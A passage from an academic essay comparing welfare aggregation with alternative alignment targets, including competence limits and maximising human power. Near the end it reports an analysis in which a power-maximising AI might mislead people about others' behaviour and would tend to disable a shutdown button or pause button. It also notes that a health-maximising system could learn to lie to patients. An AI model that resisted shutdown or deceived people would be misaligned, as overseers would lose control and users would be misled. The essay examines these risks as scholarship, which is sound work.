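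Korsgaard's argument also proves less than it seems to, because a defender of the sum does not have to claim that the total is good for anyone. Harsanyi derived his weighted sum from conditions on how society should choose, and none of them involves a collective person who enjoys the result. Korsgaard reasons similarly when she compares a happy world with a miserable one whose inhabitants are entirely different. No individual is better off in the happy world, but she calls it better because a creator ought to choose it. A utilitarian can likewise say that the option with the highest total is better because an impartial chooser ought to choose it. Whether that is true is a moral question, and the premise that everything good is good for someone doesn't settle it.

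Maximising a total can serve the common good in her sense when nobody knows who will lose, as in the earlier argument for accepting A. In the rescue case, six people who didn't know which of them would be alone would each have a 5/6 chance of surviving if the rescuer saved the larger group, but only a 1/2 chance if the rescuer tossed a coin. That argument doesn't apply to Adam, who already knows he will lose his chocolate.

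### Requirements that come before preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to the preferences themselves, not to how they are aggregated. They argue that people can sincerely hold, and even agree on, preferences that keep a society corrupt or badly informed. They also reject negotiated norms, since people with harmful values may negotiate harmful norms.

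One of their examples is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services in parts of the Middle East. In surveys they cite, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job this way was common, and fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe was never justifiable. A system that adapted to these attitudes would help its users exploit their connections, which would strengthen the practice.

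The figure of nine in ten measures what people think happens, which may not be what they want. Suppose everyone gets 2 if all use connections and 5 if nobody does, while a lone user gets 6 and a lone refuser gets 1. Each person does better by using connections whatever the others do, yet they all prefer a society where nobody does to one where everyone does. A welfare function would select the society where nobody does. The example is therefore a good argument against learning from what people do in bad circumstances, but a weaker one against satisfying their preferences about how society should be.

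Other examples are harder to answer in this way. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Those adults may want exactly what they say they want. Defenders of aggregation can reply that children belong to the population too, so their suffering counts. But the result then depends on how many people are on each side and how their preferences are weighted, as it does with malicious preferences.

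Kazeev and Phan propose that a system should aim for competence instead of aggregate preference. A competent system solves the user's problem, but it must stay within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They want tests of each that don't depend on anyone's approval. A developer can test accuracy by checking the system's forecasts against events, and honesty by checking whether the confidence it expresses matches the probabilities it computes internally. The three limits are absolute in principle, so a system may not break one for the sake of a better outcome. If exaggerating the benefits of a treatment made patients take it more reliably, a system that only maximised health could learn to lie to them, which the honesty requirement forbids. Lawfulness seems the least secure of the three limits, because Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law by how predictably and impersonally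 officials apply the rules, and officials can apply an unjust law very predictably.

Like rights, these limits remove policies from the definition's feasible set but don't rank those that remain. Kazeev and Phan leave many trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, to people's own values, and they measure competence by the user's goal. A system that serves people with conflicting goals therefore still needs a way to weigh those goals, which a welfare function could provide. Kazeev and Phan also defend their requirements by arguing that accurate information, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. If so, a system that maximised informed preferences would usually meet those requirements anyway. The two ideals differ when a lie would benefit everyone and people would, on reflection, want the system to tell it.

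### Adding up power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI system increase people's ability to reach their goals without trying to find out what those goals are. Heitzig and Potham think this would be safer because people's preferences change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

They start with a wide range of goals that a person might have. For each goal, the system estimates the probability V that she would reach it if she tried, allowing for her limited knowledge and her mistakes. With the settings they suggest, it then adds up the squares:

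X = V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …

Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has X = 2. Someone who can aim for any one of four outcomes, but achieve it only with probability 1/2, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1. Squaring the probabilities therefore gives more weight to reliable control. A person's power is the base-2 logarithm of X, so a certain choice between two outcomes gives one bit of power.

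To combine n people, the system tries to keep the following sum low:

1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/Xₙ.

A further adjustment discourages the system from concentrating everybody's power at particular times. At any one time, the resulting objective ranks options exactly as the family of welfare functions described earlier does when μ = −1, with X in place of utility. Heitzig and Potham therefore keep aggregation but change what the system aggregates.

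They chose the formula partly to protect a person's last remaining choice. Taking away one of her two options raises her term from 0.5 to 1. Anybody else who has at least two options has a term of 0.5 or less, so no gain to one such person can make up for her loss. But gains to several people can. If two others go from two options to five, each of their terms falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a total improvement of 0.6 against her loss of 0.5. As with any welfare function that adds up separate terms, gains to enough other people can outweigh one person's loss.

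The system maximises this objective only softly, usually choosing better actions but sometimes choosing others. This is intended to limit the damage if the measure of power leaves out something important. In the paper's experiment, the system was 32 times as likely to choose an action with half the expected loss of another. The experiment placed a robot and one simulated human in a small grid, with a locked door between the human and its goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it was never told the human's goal. With only one human, the experiment did not test how the system would trade one person's power against another's.

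Heitzig and Potham also analysed what such a system would tend to do in other situations, and some of the results are worrying. It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped those people reach their goals. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because once destroyed it could no longer help anyone. It might also disable a pause button if it considered itself very helpful.

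The strongest reason to keep preferences is that options differ in importance. Measured by the number of options, a choice between 1,000 shades of paint counts for about ten bits, while a choice about whether to have an operation counts for one. A designer could correct this by listing fewer goals about paint, but she would need to know what people care about. Heitzig and Potham avoid learning each person's actual goals, but someone still has to decide which possible goals to count and how finely to divide them.

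### What the critics reject

Korsgaard rejects summing people's interests, as do contractualists who think a policy needs a justification that each person could accept. Replacing the sum with a product or a minimum would not fully satisfy them, since either still turns many people's interests into one score. Levine and colleagues only partly belong in this group, because the agreement they describe can be the option with the highest score.

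Edelman and colleagues, Kazeev and Phan, and Heitzig and Potham all argue that preferences are the wrong thing to sum. Only Heitzig and Potham, whose proposal is based on power, offer a complete replacement for the utility functions. Kazeev and Phan's floor of objective requirements restricts which policies a system may choose, and the thick models of value that Edelman and colleagues propose still need a method for combining what different people care about.

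*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* shares both of these objections, but it also rejects a single ideal for all systems. A survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that even one language model can have several targets. Suppose 50 per cent of a city's residents want many more car-free streets, 30 per cent want them with exemptions and 20 per cent want no change. A model could describe all three positions, argue faithfully from whichever one the user specifies, or give each answer as often as residents do. Wu and Bodhwani grant that combining preferences into one answer can be useful when a system has to choose an action, such as a plan for the streets.

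A welfare function can take account of these differences. If each resident values only an answer that matches her own position, at 1, giving the answers in proportion to their support yields an average of

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38,

while always giving the most popular answer yields 0.5. If residents would rather see all the positions fairly described, that response scores higher than either. Whether to have one system or many, and which norms each should follow, are also choices that a welfare function can rank. The remaining disagreement is about whether people need such a ranking before they can settle on norms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* holds that they do not, and that agreeing on particular rules is far easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences.
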